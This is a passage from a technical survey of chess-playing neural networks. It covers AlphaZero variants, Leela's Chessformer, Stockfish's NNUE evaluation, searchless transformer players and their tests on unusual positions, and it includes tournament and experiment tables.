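Here φ lists which piece stands on each square after a move, along with castling rights, and ψᵢ is the average of these lists over player i's games. Player j is the teammate whose average is closest to player i's, at distance d. If player i castles queenside more often than player j, positions with the king on the queenside earn player i a bonus. The bonus shrinks to zero when d reaches the chosen distance ℓ. Beyond ℓ it becomes a penalty, which draws the players back together. Without this limit, players could become very different by playing badly.

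The trained players preferred different openings, pawn structures and sides for castling. As a group, they solved more puzzles than AlphaZero in all five test sets, including some Penrose positions. Part of this advantage comes from having several tries, because the most generous score counts a puzzle as solved if any player finds the answer. Even a group of AlphaZeros that differed only in their random starting weights solved more than a single one. But the extra tries don't explain the whole advantage, because diverse teams did better than more uniform ones, and player 0 alone beat the ordinary AlphaZero.

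In tests on complete games, the program has to choose a player without being given the right answer. The best single player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Choosing among the players, which had specialised in different openings, raised the lead to 50 points, about the same as AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in 2018. Ordinary self-play had therefore missed some possible improvements, even in normal chess.

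### Leela's training

The open-source engine Leela let people outside DeepMind test AlphaZero's method. Leela won the main event of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running online competition, in 2019 and 2020, beating Stockfish in the 100-game finals by 53.5–46.5 and 52.5–47.5. These wins are independent evidence that self-play and tree search could produce an engine comparable in strength to Stockfish.

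Generating games takes by far the most computation in the cycle, since every position requires hundreds of network evaluations. Monroe and colleagues therefore trained their Chessformer network on existing games from a Leela self-play run of April 2024, in which an earlier transformer had searched 600 positions per move. They kept only the games played after Leela's strength had levelled off. Chessformer learned to predict the visit shares and results from these games without playing any of its own.

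It became stronger than the network that had generated the games. Its larger size and longer training may have helped, but its targets were also better than that network's own policy because they included the benefit of search. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that Chessformers reached nearly the same strength whether the games came from convolutional networks or other Chessformers. They concluded that the strength of the teacher (the network combined with its search) matters far more than the network's architecture.

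They then put the Chessformer into the full Leela engine and played it against the same engine with an older convolutional network of almost equal size. Each match had 2,000 games:

| Simulations per game (older network) | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 846 | 931 | 223 | 112 ± 7 |
| 320,000 | 806 | 1,008 | 186 | 111 ± 7 |
| 640,000 | 779 | 1,031 | 190 | 105 ± 7 |

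This is a large gain for a top engine. Stockfish took 14 months to improve by about 46 points, from version 16 to version 17. However, at the speeds Monroe and colleagues report, each player had a base time of only about 8 to 32 seconds for the whole game, so the gain may differ in long tournament games. The two networks also came from separate training runs, so some of the difference may be due to training rather than design.

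### Leela and Stockfish in tournaments

Leela has won three TCEC side events with Chessformer networks. It beat Stockfish in the final of Cup 11, a knockout for 32 engines, and finished first in Swiss 6 and Swiss 7, which each had about 40 entrants. Monroe and colleagues say these networks were earlier and weaker than the one that gained more than 100 points in their own matches. The wins show that the design worked in competition, but not how strong the final network is.

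Stockfish has since regained both titles. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, it won every Cup from the 12th to the 16th, in January 2026, as well as Swiss 8 and 9. Leela was runner-up each time. Stockfish has also won the main event 12 times in a row. Leela lost six consecutive finals to it between 2022 and 2025:

| Season | Stockfish | Leela |
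|---|---|---|
| 23 (2022) | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 24 (2023) | 52 | 48 |
| 25 (2023) | 52 | 48 |
| 26 (2024) | 57 | 43 |
| 27 (2024–25) | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 28 (2025) | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Leela missed the Season 29 final, in which Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59–41 in April 2026. One member of the TalkChess forum said Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the Premier Division, the qualifying stage. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, replied that the division had too few games for the result to count, and that Leela's past finals had been closer than Reckless's.

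Estimates of how far Leela trails Stockfish vary. Leela's score in the Season 28 final corresponds to a deficit of about 50 Elo points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports a gap of 208 points, with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, on CCRL's list for games at 40 moves in 15 minutes as of 19 April 2026. The final and the list use different opponents, time limits and hardware. Hardware matters especially for Leela, whose large network needs powerful graphics processors to search quickly, while Stockfish runs on ordinary processor cores. Anyone organising a match between them must therefore decide how many cores to treat as equivalent to a graphics card.

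## Small networks inside a conventional search: NNUE and Stockfish

Stockfish doesn't need a graphics card because its network does very little new arithmetic for each position. Earlier networks, such as those in NeuroChess and Giraffe, were too slow. An alpha-beta program that spends longer on each evaluation searches fewer positions, so a more accurate network can make it weaker.

Lombardo measured this trade-off by training networks of 16 sizes and running each in the same engine, with a tenth of a second per move. Five of them show the pattern (ratings are relative to the average of all 16):

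| First layer | Second layer | Prediction error | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 0.0035 | +86 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 0.0027 | +114 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.0024 | +104 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.0025 | −109 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 0.0022 | −187 |

Although the largest network made the best predictions, it played the worst chess, 300 rating points below the strongest network. Nearly all of that loss in strength came from widening the second layer. Widening the first layer weakened play only a little, thanks to a design that came from computer shogi.

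### Inputs tied to a king

*高速に差分計算可能なニューラルネットワーク型将棋評価関数* (Nasu, 2018) introduced a shogi evaluation called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the initials are reversed). Most strong shogi programs then used a weighted sum over the positions of three pieces at a time. This is fast because after a move the program only subtracts the weights of combinations that have disappeared and adds those of new ones. But each combination always has the same weight, even in situations where it is useless. Convolutional networks don't have this limitation, but most shogi programs that used them relied on graphics cards and evaluated positions in batches. Batching suits alpha-beta search poorly because one position's score often determines which position the program looks at next. Nasu wanted a network that could evaluate one position at a time on an ordinary processor.

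Each NNUE input is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and my bishop is on c4". There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of other piece, which makes 40,960 inputs. The network receives two lists of these inputs, one from each player's point of view, using that player's king. Nasu named the scheme HalfKP (K for king, P for piece) because each list leaves out the enemy king, though the two lists together describe the whole board.

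A piece can therefore have a different weight for every square its king might occupy, so the network can learn that a pawn on g2 matters more when the king is behind it. This worsens the problem Lai feared with bitmaps, because there are now 64 sets of weights, one for each king square, and an example with the king on g1 doesn't change the weights for a king on h1. NNUE makes up for this with a great deal of training data.

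### Updating the first layer

There are at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 of the 40,960 inputs in each list are 1, and the rest are 0. Each input has a column of weights, one for each neuron in the first layer. The layer's result is the sum of the columns for the inputs that are 1, plus a constant. Nasu used 256 neurons, so each list produces 256 sums.

The program keeps these sums in memory. If v(p) is the list of sums for position p, and one move leads to position q, then:

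v(q) = v(p) − (columns of inputs that switched off) + (columns of inputs that switched on)

Suppose White has a king on g1 and a bishop on c4, and moves the bishop to b3. In White's list, "king g1, bishop c4" switches off and "king g1, bishop b3" switches on. With invented weights, three of the 256 sums might change like this:

| | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
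| Column to subtract (bishop on c4) | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Column to add (bishop on b3) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| After the move | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.80 |

The sums for Black's list change in the same way, using two other columns. With all the pieces on the board, calculating one list's sums from scratch would take 30 columns, or 7,680 additions, while updating them takes two columns, or 512 additions and subtractions. A capture also requires subtracting the captured piece's column.

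A king move takes more computation. Every input that was 1 in that player's list includes the king's old square, so they all become 0 and the program has to sum as many as 30 columns again. The opponent's list doesn't include this king, so it changes only when the king captures a piece or when castling moves a rook.

Lai had already suggested caching a network's intermediate activations so that the program could reuse them. Nasu designed the whole network around such reuse.

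### Small layers and whole numbers

The next step raises any sum below 0 to 0 and lowers any sum above 1 to 1, so the three sums in the example become 0.45, 0 and 0.80. The program then joins the two sets of 256 results, starting with the set for the player whose turn it is, so that the network can take the turn into account. Two layers of 32 neurons and a single output then produce the score.

The program has to calculate these later layers in full each time, because the limits at 0 and 1 prevent it from adding and subtracting changes. The later layers are tiny, though: in Nasu's shogi network, which has 125,388 inputs per list, they contain 17,440 weights, while the first layer contains 32 million. More than 99.9% of the weights are therefore in the first layer, where a typical move affects only a few columns. A wider second layer gives the program more to recalculate, which explains Lombardo's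 result.

The network also uses small whole numbers instead of decimals, so a processor can handle dozens of them with one instruction. In the Stockfish scheme that Lombardo adopted, an activation between 0 and 1 becomes a whole number from 0 to 127. The program multiplies the later layers' weights by 64 and rounds them, so a weight of 0.30 becomes 19. In a test on 100,000 positions, the rounding almost never changed the predicted chance of winning by more than 3 percentage points.

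Nasu chose the layer sizes so that a program could search about as many positions per second as it could with the three-piece sum, but published no experiments with the design.

### Stockfish changes its evaluation

Stockfish adopted NNUE on 6 August 2020. Because the hand-written evaluation was still available, the developers could play the two versions against each other with the same search. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network was 93 ± 2 Elo points stronger, according to Stockfish's announcement. In another 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 ± 2 points.

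The network achieved this even though it roughly halved the search speed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Both sides had the same time, so the network's accuracy more than made up for the slower search.

In a change dated the same day, the developers saved time by using the network only in positions where material was fairly balanced and the faster hand-written function for the rest. The article *Stockfish NNUE* puts the speed gain at up to 10%.

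The main changes to the evaluation since then are as follows. (A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed.)

| Release | Change to the evaluation | Result against the previous main version |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | First neural network | At least ten times more game pairs won than lost |
| Stockfish 14 | Larger network, trained partly on Leela's scores | Four times more game pairs won than lost |
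| Stockfish 16 | Wider first layer | Up to 50 Elo |
| Stockfish 16.1 | Hand-written function removed; second, smaller network added for easily decided positions | Up to 27 Elo |
| Stockfish 18 | Inputs for threats | Up to 46 Elo |
| Stockfish 19 | Inputs for pairs of pawns; second network removed | Up to 44 Elo |

Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports an estimated lead of 130 Elo points over version 11. Such figures measure whole programs, and most releases also improved the search, so the network accounts for only part of the gain.

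Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation from the code in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had been about 90 points in 2020. Better networks probably explain much of the increase, but the developers had also spent three years tuning the search to work with them.

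### Learning from searches, then from Leela

Stockfish's first networks learned to predict the scores of moderately deep searches on millions of positions. The earliest of these searches used the hand-written evaluation, so the networks picked up some of the human knowledge in it. They could also improve on that evaluation, because a search score reflects consequences several moves ahead that the hand-written function alone did not capture.

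NNUE networks are trained on quiet positions because quiescence search has usually settled the captures before the network runs. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (Tan and Medina, 2024) describes a strict filter for Chinese chess. It removes every position with a check, and any whose immediate evaluation differs from its quiescence score by more than 0.6 pawns or from a deeper search's score by more than 0.7. Networks trained on unsettled positions sometimes gave away pieces. With the filter, a small network beat the simple piece-square evaluation used to produce its training scores by about 100 Elo points, though the paper doesn't give the number of games played.

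Before comparing the network's score with the target, the training program converts both to a chance of winning. Lombardo fitted this formula to 100 million scores, on a scale of roughly 100 points to a pawn:

W(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 1.28) / 297.21))

A rise in the score from 50 to 550 increases the chance of winning from 54% to 86%, while a rise from 7,500 to 8,000 changes it very little. Training therefore focuses on positions that are still undecided, as it did in KnightCap, which used a tanh function.

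Lombardo also tried training without any scores. The network learned only that the move Stockfish played should lead to a better position than a random legal move, and that a position's value should stay the same after the played move, apart from the change of sign. The best network trained this way was about 235 Elo points weaker than one trained on scores. Unlike scores, played moves don't show how much better one position is than another.

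The source of the scores changed in 2021 with version 14, which was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish's own searches. Version 16.1 still used both. Its first training stage used 48 billion positions from games in which Stockfish searched 5,000 positions per move. Later stages used Leela's data, which Lombardo says is more accurate but takes more computation to produce. For version 19, the Stockfish team reports using hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

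Leela learned chess through self-play, and these scores pass some of what it learned to Stockfish. DeepChess also trained a small network to copy a large one, but its two networks shared a design. Here, a large network built for a tree search that averages evaluations is used to train a much smaller one built for alpha-beta. Stockfish can beat Leela even with a less accurate network, because the small network lets it examine far more positions, over 500 million a second on the most powerful hardware. The release figures don't show how much Leela's scores contributed, because the network's design changed at the same time.

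Better data also made larger networks worthwhile. Stockfish's developers widened the first layer from 1,024 to 1,536 neurons after improvements to the training data, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651* (2023), which reprints their notes. Lombardo reports that the layer had reached 2,560 neurons by 2024.

### Threats and pawns return as inputs

For its first few years in Stockfish, the network received little more than the locations of the pieces. A bishop on c4 attacks a pawn on f7 only if d5 and e6 are empty, and the network had to compute this in its few small layers. Stockfish 18 added inputs that encode such attacks directly. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) gives a simplified explanation, in which each input stands for a pair of pieces on particular squares and is 1 when the first attacks the square of the second.

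The developers tested this change separately from the rest of version 18:

| Thinking time | Games | Wins | Losses | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 63,424 | 16,956 | 16,591 | 2 Elo |
| Long | 27,876 | 7,417 | 7,110 | 4 Elo |
| Very long | 12,458 | 3,353 | 3,102 | 7 Elo |

On ARM processors, the kind used in most phones, they estimated a gain of about 14 points with long thinking times. The new inputs therefore explain only part of version 18's 46 points. One member of the TalkChess forum found it confusing that the gain grew with thinking time, since a deeper search should depend less on the evaluation. Another replied in *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025) that the new inputs slow the program down, so it needs enough time to make up for the lost speed, and that a more accurate evaluation may also make the search more efficient.

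An input can improve a network's predictions but weaken the engine if it takes too long to compute. Lombardo added inputs for the squares that each type of piece could move to, which reduced the prediction error by about 10% but made the engine 261 Elo points weaker. These inputs required about ten extra updates per move, compared with 1.6 for piece locations alone. Inputs that only counted the available moves needed fewer than four extra updates, yet the engine lost 281 points. The updates therefore can't fully explain the loss, and much of the slowdown probably came from working out the available moves.

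Stockfish's developers have since removed some threat inputs and added others. In February 2026 they removed attacks on kings, which saved about 0.8 updates per move without a detectable loss of strength, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). In April they added inputs for a pawn blocked by another pawn directly in front of it. The test results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) correspond to a gain of only one or two Elo points.

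In 2015, Lai listed threats and pawn structure among the features Stockfish's hand-written function scored, and Giraffe's inputs included attackers and defenders. In that sense, programmers are again choosing which features to give the network. But they no longer set the bonuses and penalties. The network learns from Leela's scores how much each attack or pair of pawns is worth. Stockfish's developers credit the pawn-pair inputs with making version 19 stronger but give no separate figure for them.

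## Choosing a move without search, and how this carries over to unusual positions

Stockfish's network has to be small because the search calls it millions of times per second. A program that doesn't search can use a far larger network, since it runs the network only once per turn, or once for each legal move. Playing without search also measures how much of a program's strength comes from the network and how much from search.

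### Copying Stockfish's judgement

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how closely a large transformer could approximate the results of Stockfish's search. They collected about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, a free chess website. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds scoring each position and another 50 scoring each legal move. Producing the 15.3 billion move scores would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

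They trained networks on three different targets:

| Target | What the network predicts | How the program chooses a move | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | Which move Stockfish prefers | Plays the move with the highest probability | 1 |
| Position value | The chance of winning from a position | Makes each legal move and picks the position that is worst for the opponent | One per legal move |
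| Move value | The chance of winning after a given move | Enters each legal move alongside the current position and picks the highest value | One per legal move |

Both value targets start as Stockfish scores, converted to a chance of winning with a formula much like the one used to train NNUE networks. An advantage of one pawn, for example, becomes 59.1%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network gives each bin a probability. The training target spreads over neighbouring bins, so the network is penalised less for a near miss than for a large error. For a value of 59.1%, the correct bin gets about 49% of the target, the bin above it 29% and the bin below it 18%. When choosing a move, the program averages the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

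In a test with a smaller network, predicting bins instead of a single number raised agreement with Stockfish's best move from 58.9% to 61.8%. Puzzle accuracy rose less, from 80.8% to 82.0%.

The choice of target mattered more. Ruoss and colleagues trained a 9-million-parameter network on each target and played the three against each other, with the best-move network's rating set to zero:

| Target | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of training examples |
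|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0 | 0 |
| Position value | +257 | +264 |
| Move value | +492 | +252 |

When all three networks learned from the same games, the one trained on move values did best, but only because each position supplies about 30 move values and one position value. With equal numbers of examples, the two value networks did equally well. The best-move network still did much worse, probably because its labels omit the values of the other moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that a policy trained on Stockfish's full ranking of moves would do almost as well as the value networks.

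Two other tests show what limited the networks. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each position did not raise puzzle accuracy, so better labels would not have helped at that scale. But when positions appeared in training as often as they do in real games, the network spent much of its training on the same few openings, and accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

### What a rating of 2895 means

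The largest network has 270 million parameters and learned move values. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a solution counts only if every move is right. In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. In 228 games there, nearly all against other programs, it was rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues used this second rating to fix the scale of their own engine tournament, so the network's tournament rating of 2299 is not independent confirmation.

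The two ratings, 2895 against people and 2299 against programs, aren't on one scale, because people on Lichess rarely play programs and few games connect the two groups. If they were, a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against one rated 2299. Stockfish's results show the mismatch. With 50 milliseconds for each legal move, it was rated 2713 against programs, lower than its student's rating against people, yet it finished 412 points ahead of the student in the tournament.

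Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the gap. The first is that people resign lost positions, while programs play on and the network has to deliver checkmate. Its training labels treated all forced mates as equal, so it may switch between a mate in three and a mate in five without ever finishing the game. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed that they were winning. The Lichess player therefore used search in these positions.

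Programs also punish tactical mistakes more reliably than people do. Players of at least National Master level who studied the network's games described an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices, which works well against people in fast games. Most of the network's losses to programs resulted from a single blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop, missing a reply that even a shallow search would have found. White pushed a pawn to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to take it on the next move.

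A third set of opponents gives different numbers again. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, played Ruoss and colleagues' networks against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000, with 1,000 games each:

| Network | Ruoss and colleagues' tournament | Badanin's test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2403 |
| 136 million | 2259 | 2584 |
| 270 million | 2299 | 2505 |

The smallest network's rating rose by almost 400 points when the opponent changed, and the two larger networks swapped ranks. The larger networks' ratings in Badanin's test imply scores of about 97% and 95%. At scores this high, a difference of two percentage points corresponds to about 80 rating points, so this test is a poor way to rank them.

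*Beyond Search-Imitation* calls all such networks master level rather than grandmaster level. Online ratings tend to be higher than in-person tournament ratings, and no searchless network has played a series of games at classical time limits, where players have hours to think. The only reported result against a person outside Lichess comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which a Leela network won all five games against a player rated over 2100. This proves little, because someone rated 300 points above their opponent would win five in a row almost half the time if there were no draws.

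### One pass or one pass per move

Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament between Ruoss and colleagues' networks, Leela's Chessformer (the transformer with one token per square), and an older convolutional network from Leela. Every pair played 200 games, and the 270-million-parameter network's rating was again fixed at 2299. The last column gives the estimated number of arithmetic operations needed to choose a move, assuming 20 legal moves.

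| Network | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | Policy, one pass | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, 191 million | Value of each position | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | Value of each move | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela convolutional, 195 million | Policy, one pass | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
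| Leela convolutional, 195 million | Value of each position | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |

With a single pass, Chessformer was about 75 points stronger than the 270-million-parameter network and needed less than a fiftieth of the computation. The two were about equal on puzzles. The difference in strength can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the training data and inputs also differed. Chessformer learned from Leela's self-play searches and receives the current position and the previous seven, while Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's scores and receives only the current position. The two Leela networks are a closer comparison because they are almost the same size. Chessformer was nearly 280 points stronger than the other Leela network with one pass, although these two also came from separate training runs.

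Choosing moves by value added 92 points to Chessformer's rating but required 20 times as much computation. Whether this still counts as playing without search is debatable, because a one-ply minimax search does the same thing. *Beyond Search-Imitation* therefore calls Ruoss and colleagues' network a "depth-one move selector".

Their network is a harder case than Chessformer, because the program never makes the move on a board. It gives the network the current position and the name of a move, such as "c4b3", and the network has to infer what the move would change. This seems to make little difference to strength. In the test with equal numbers of examples, the network given the move's name and the one given the resulting position were 12 points apart, well within the margin of error.

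In the ordinary sense of the word, evaluating every successor position is a search, though the shallowest possible one. It doesn't consider the opponent's replies except through the network's own judgement, so it gives no protection against a blunder like the bishop capture on h3. A one-pass policy is the purer test of what a network can do without search. (Whether such a network works through future moves inside that one pass is a separate question, which takes experiments on its activations to answer.)

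Deeper search adds far more:

| Program | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| An earlier Leela network, 400 simulations | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| ChessLFM, a small language model trained on chess, three-ply search | 1687 | 2001 | 314 |
| A self-play network trained on limited hardware, 100,000 simulations | 1658 | 3251 | 1,593 |

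The first two rows come from Ruoss and colleagues, the third from Badanin, and the last from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. Each uses its own scale, so only the gains are worth comparing. Returns diminish as the search grows. For example, in the last row, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added only 137 of the 1,593 points.

### Training a network for play without search

Chessformer's policy learned to predict how a search would divide its visits among the possible moves, but a searchless program plays only the top move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* identifies two problems with this training for searchless play. A search can visit a move many times because the move needs checking, not because it is best. The training positions also come from games played with search, while a searchless player makes different mistakes and so reaches different positions.

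To remedy this, the researchers had the network play itself without search and learn from the outcome of each move. They started from Leela's released Chessformer and ran 1,024 games at once. At each step, the network made one move in every game, and they updated its weights. After 2,000 steps it had made about two million moves, far fewer than AlphaZero made in training.

Let v(s) be the value the network gives position s for the player to move, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a move leads to position s′, where the opponent is to move, its advantage is:

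A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Suppose the network values a position at 0.55, makes a move, and then values the new position at 0.35 for the opponent. The player's prospects have risen to 0.65, so A is +0.10, and training raises the probability of that move. If A is negative, training lowers it. (A slowly changing copy of the network supplies v(s′), which keeps the targets stable.)

Used alone, this method is self-reinforcing. Moves that look good get played more often, and a move whose probability reaches zero is never played again. Without a safeguard, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single four-ply opening. The usual safeguard is a bonus for spreading probability evenly. But most legal moves in chess are bad, so the bonus leads the network to play many moves that no strong player would consider.

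*Beyond Search-Imitation* instead adds a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network liked. If p₀ is the original policy and p the new one, the penalty is:

Σₐ p₀(a) log (p₀(a) / p(a))

Suppose the original policy gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Changing them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.09, while changing them to 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.50, mostly because the third move's probability falls nearly to zero. Ignoring a move to which the original network gave very little probability adds almost nothing to the penalty. The original policy is a suitable reference because it learned from searches that explored several moves.

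The gains were small:

| Version | Puzzles solved | Elo change | Wins–draws–losses against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chessformer | 93.9% | 0 | – |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.7% | +16.6 ± 8.3 | 361–318–321 |
| Same, with less random play in decided games | 94.9% | +11.7 ± 8.3 | 385–267–348 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions instead | 96.8% | −258.0 ± 9.1 | 169–101–730 |

Part of the 16.6-point rise is probably luck, because it was the largest among many versions and the researchers trained each version only once. The puzzle results are more reliable because they come from 100,000 puzzles. Training directly on puzzle solutions (last row) raised accuracy on unseen puzzles by three percentage points but made the network far weaker in games. A network trained only on positions with a winning tactic gets no training in the quiet moves that make up most of a game.

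The researchers also looked at which mistakes the training had fixed. The original network chose the wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and in 71% of these it ranked the right move second. The version with less random play in decided games found the right move in 29% of the positions where the original had ranked it second, 11% where it had ranked it third, and none where it had ranked it sixth or lower. The method mostly reorders moves that the network already ranked highly.

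Its learning signal is close to the one-move lookup in the previous comparison, because the policy learns which move to prefer from the value of the next position. Choosing moves by value gained Chessformer 92 points. Two thousand training steps gave the one-pass policy less than a fifth of that gain, although a longer run might do better.

### Positions unlike the training data

A network trained to copy Stockfish on hundreds of millions of positions can't rely on memorized positions alone, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. Of Ruoss and colleagues' ordinary test positions, 14.7% were also in the training data, mostly from the first few moves, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were. A new position can still closely resemble a familiar one, so a harder test needs positions that differ from the training data in some systematic way.

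In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on Ruoss and colleagues' best-move data. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as two queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only after a pawn promotes, and they made up less than half a percent of the data. The network could choose any of the 1,968 moves that a piece could ever make, including moves that were illegal in the given position.

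They then tested it on the kinds of positions they had removed, on shuffled starting positions from Fischer Random chess, and on artificial boards where White had two to four rooks and up to 15 knights:

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
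| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Fischer Random starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network almost always chose legal moves. About 30 of the 1,968 moves it could choose from are legal in a given position, so random choices would be legal less than 2% of the time. Its only illegal moves in the puzzles involved pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their own king from attack. It made these mistakes in 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pin.

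A network can also play well without learning which moves are legal. Ruoss and colleagues trained their move-value networks only on legal moves. When one of these networks rated all 1,968 moves, its highest-rated move was legal in just 0.5% of ordinary positions. During play, the program supplies the list of legal moves.

Move quality is harder to judge from the table. The puzzles give the fairest comparison because each has only one good move, and agreement with Stockfish on them fell by less than three percentage points. The much lower figures for game positions with extra pieces may understate the quality of the network's moves, because a player with two queens often has many winning moves. The same may be true of the boards full of knights and rooks, but these can have dozens of legal moves, and random moves might match Stockfish's about as often as the network's did.

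### Whole games in chess variants

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play 100 full games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. They tested it on ordinary chess, Fischer Random chess and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Stockfish can't play Horde, so they used a related engine, Fairy-Stockfish, for those games.

| Game | Legal moves | Score | Place among six |
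|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 61% | 3rd |
| Fischer Random | 99.4% | 36% | 5th |
| Horde | 96.0% | 15% | 6th |

The drop from 61% to 36% came against the same opponents, which choose their moves by searching and so depend less on a familiar setup. In Horde the network still won 76 of its 500 games. It won 45 as Black, where the whole aim is to take pieces, and 31 as White.

Results on Lichess seem to conflict. Mészáros and colleagues' network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Fischer Random, so it apparently got no weaker. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network fell from 2054 to 1539 against other programs. The opponents may explain the difference. People made up 57% of the first network's opponents in Fischer Random but 14% in ordinary chess, and people, like the network, rely on learned openings and patterns. If a network and its opponents all get weaker in an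 unfamiliar game, its rating need not fall. Programs that search don't get much weaker, so a network that does will lose rating against them. The ratings also come from separate pools and from only about 100 games each, so the tournament against fixed opponents is better evidence.

The network seems to have gone wrong in Fischer Random by repeating moves from ordinary openings when the reasons for them no longer applied. Across 959 starting positions, it moved the queen's pawn or the queen's bishop's pawn two squares (d4 or c4, the two most common moves in many queenside openings) 695 times. Stockfish chose those moves 267 times and varied its play much more with the arrangement of the pieces.

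### Memory or general skill?

Mészáros and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the network had learned rules it could combine in new ways. It had never seen a board with three queens, yet it moved them correctly, and it solved puzzles with extra pieces almost as well as ordinary puzzles. During training, it learned to move only its own pieces before it learned how each of them moves, which they take as a sign that it learns the game in separate parts.

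A more sceptical reading is that these tests require less generalisation than they seem to. A third queen moves exactly like the first, and the network had seen queens on every square millions of times. Applying a familiar rule to each piece separately is generalisation, but of a narrow kind. The network did worse at judging who stands better and which plan suits an odd arrangement of pieces, both of which depend on how all the pieces work together.

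The two readings agree on most of the facts, and the evidence supports a position between them. The network did more than memorise positions, but its knowledge of the rules transferred better than its judgement. It is uncertain how much judgement is lost, because this network was a weak player to begin with. It was trained only to predict best moves, the least informative of the three targets, on a sixteenth as many examples as Ruoss and colleagues' largest model. Nobody has run the same tests on a network as strong as Chessformer. Researchers can also check whether a network still represents familiar chess concepts in Fischer Random positions, a test that doesn't depend on how well it plays them.

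Not every network follows the rules on unfamiliar boards. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested general-purpose language models released between 2023 and early 2026 on well-known openings, on positions reached after 20 random plies, and on boards with randomly placed pieces. With little or no step-by-step reasoning, the models made many more illegal moves as the positions became stranger, and on the random boards they played no better than chance. More reasoning helped, but it helped least on the strangest boards. Networks appear to learn how the pieces move better from chess positions alone than from text about chess, although the two studies used different positions and can't be compared directly.

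An engine that searches applies the rules correctly in any position, because programmers wrote them into its move generator. Its evaluation can still be wrong in an unusual position, but the search tests that evaluation against the moves that are actually possible. A network playing without search relies only on what it learned in training.

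## Predicting the moves people play

The networks in the previous section learned from searches by Stockfish or Leela, so predicting a blunder counted as an error. A network can instead learn to predict the move a person chose, even if it was a blunder. Such a network can serve as a practice opponent that makes humanlike mistakes, or show which positions players at a given level find difficult.

No network could predict every move correctly. If half the players at some level choose one move in a position, 30% choose a second and 20% a third, the best possible guess is right half the time.

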